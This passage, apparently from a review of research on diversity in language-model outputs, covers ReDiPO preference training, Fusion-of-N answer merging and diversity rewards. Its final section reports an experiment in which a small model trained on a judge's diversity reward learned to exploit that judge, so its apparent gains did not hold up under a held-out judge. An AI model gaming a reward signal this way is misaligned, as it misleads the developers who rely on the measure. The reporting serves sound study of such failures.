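In further tests on OLMo, choosing pairs at random produced only 5.76 distinct answers, barely more than before training. Skipping the rewriting gave 6.64, and removing the quality filter or the limit on reward differences still gave about 7.2. The gain therefore came mainly from preferring the less redundant response, and the quality controls mostly protected other abilities.

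Compliance with harmful requests fell from 4.2% to 2.9% on Qwen, from 10.4% to 8.3% on OLMo and from 22.5% to 19.2% on Llama. Each drop is within the margin of error, so the results are better evidence that safety didn't suffer than that it improved. In a separate test with story-writing prompts as training data, ReDiPO's compliance rate on Qwen was 7.5%, above the original 4.2%. A rival method that gives diverse responses more weight in training produced more distinct answers in that test (6.83 against 5.88), but its compliance rate was 29.6%.

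Quality held up on most tests. The clearest exception is Llama's accuracy in following precise formatting instructions, which fell from 74.3% to 68.4%. Qwen's conversation score also fell, from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10. On difficult real-world prompts, all three models stayed within 0.7 percentage points of their earlier scores.

Building the data took about 176,000 responses per model, plus rewriting and scoring. Training took at most about 5 hours on one GPU, and the finished model needs no extra compute to run. Samuel and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that the method could encourage wrong answers if developers apply it to factual questions. They also didn't run best-of-N on the retrained models, so a judge with a strong preference could still remove the recovered variety.

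### Combining candidates

A program can also merge the candidates instead of choosing one. In Fusion-of-N, a language model reads all N responses and writes a single answer from their most useful parts. *Making, Not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, Dsouza and colleagues) found that Fusion-of-N consistently beat best-of-N across 11 languages, both for answering users and for producing training data.

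The merging model needs careful instructions. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a method for continually training large models, shuffles the candidates and tells the merging model to answer as if addressing the task directly, because otherwise phrases about combining the best of both responses leak into the answer. It also tells the model to ignore the candidates' formatting and follow only the format the task requires.

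Khairi and colleagues' main results concern quality, and merging could either increase or reduce diversity. A merged answer can include a good idea from a candidate that best-of-N would have discarded, so a single answer may contain more variety. But repeated runs could all produce similar compromises, especially if the merging model has strong tendencies of its own.

Merging can also produce an answer that the base model would never have written. Two harmless candidates could combine into a harmful answer, so the judge should score the merged answer as well as the candidates. Merging requires one extra generation with all N candidates in the prompt.

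### Rewarding diversity directly

In an experiment published in June 2026, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to get a high diversity score from a language-model judge, and the model learned to score well with that particular judge. The judge grouped the model's correct maths solutions by approach, and each solution in a group of $n$ received a diversity reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so rarer approaches received a larger reward. They also tried $1/n$ and a smoothed version of the formula.

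The table gives the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions, as counted by the judge used in training and by a different one:

| Training | Correct on first attempt | Approaches, training judge | Approaches, held-out judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Quality only | 27.8% | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| With diversity reward (three versions) | 29.4–29.7% | 1.66–1.79 | 1.43–1.50 |

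The held-out judge counted fewer approaches after all three versions than after training for quality alone, while the training judge's counts differed little. Accuracy rose slightly, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the training judge's count could have thought that the reward had worked. The experiment covers one small model, and a stronger training judge might be harder to exploit.

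Simpler measures of diversity had problems too. When Lee and colleagues rewarded differences in wording, about 81% of the later gain in that measure came from solutions that used the same approach. Compared with training on quality alone, rewards based on equations or embeddings left slightly more approaches on the 3-billion-parameter model but fewer on a 7-billion-parameter one.

ReDiPO is less prone to this failure because it fixes its pairs before training, so the model can't keep adapting to the measure of diversity. Samuel and colleagues used embeddings to build the pairs but a separately trained classifier to count distinct answers, which makes it less likely that the model only learned to score well on the measure used in training.
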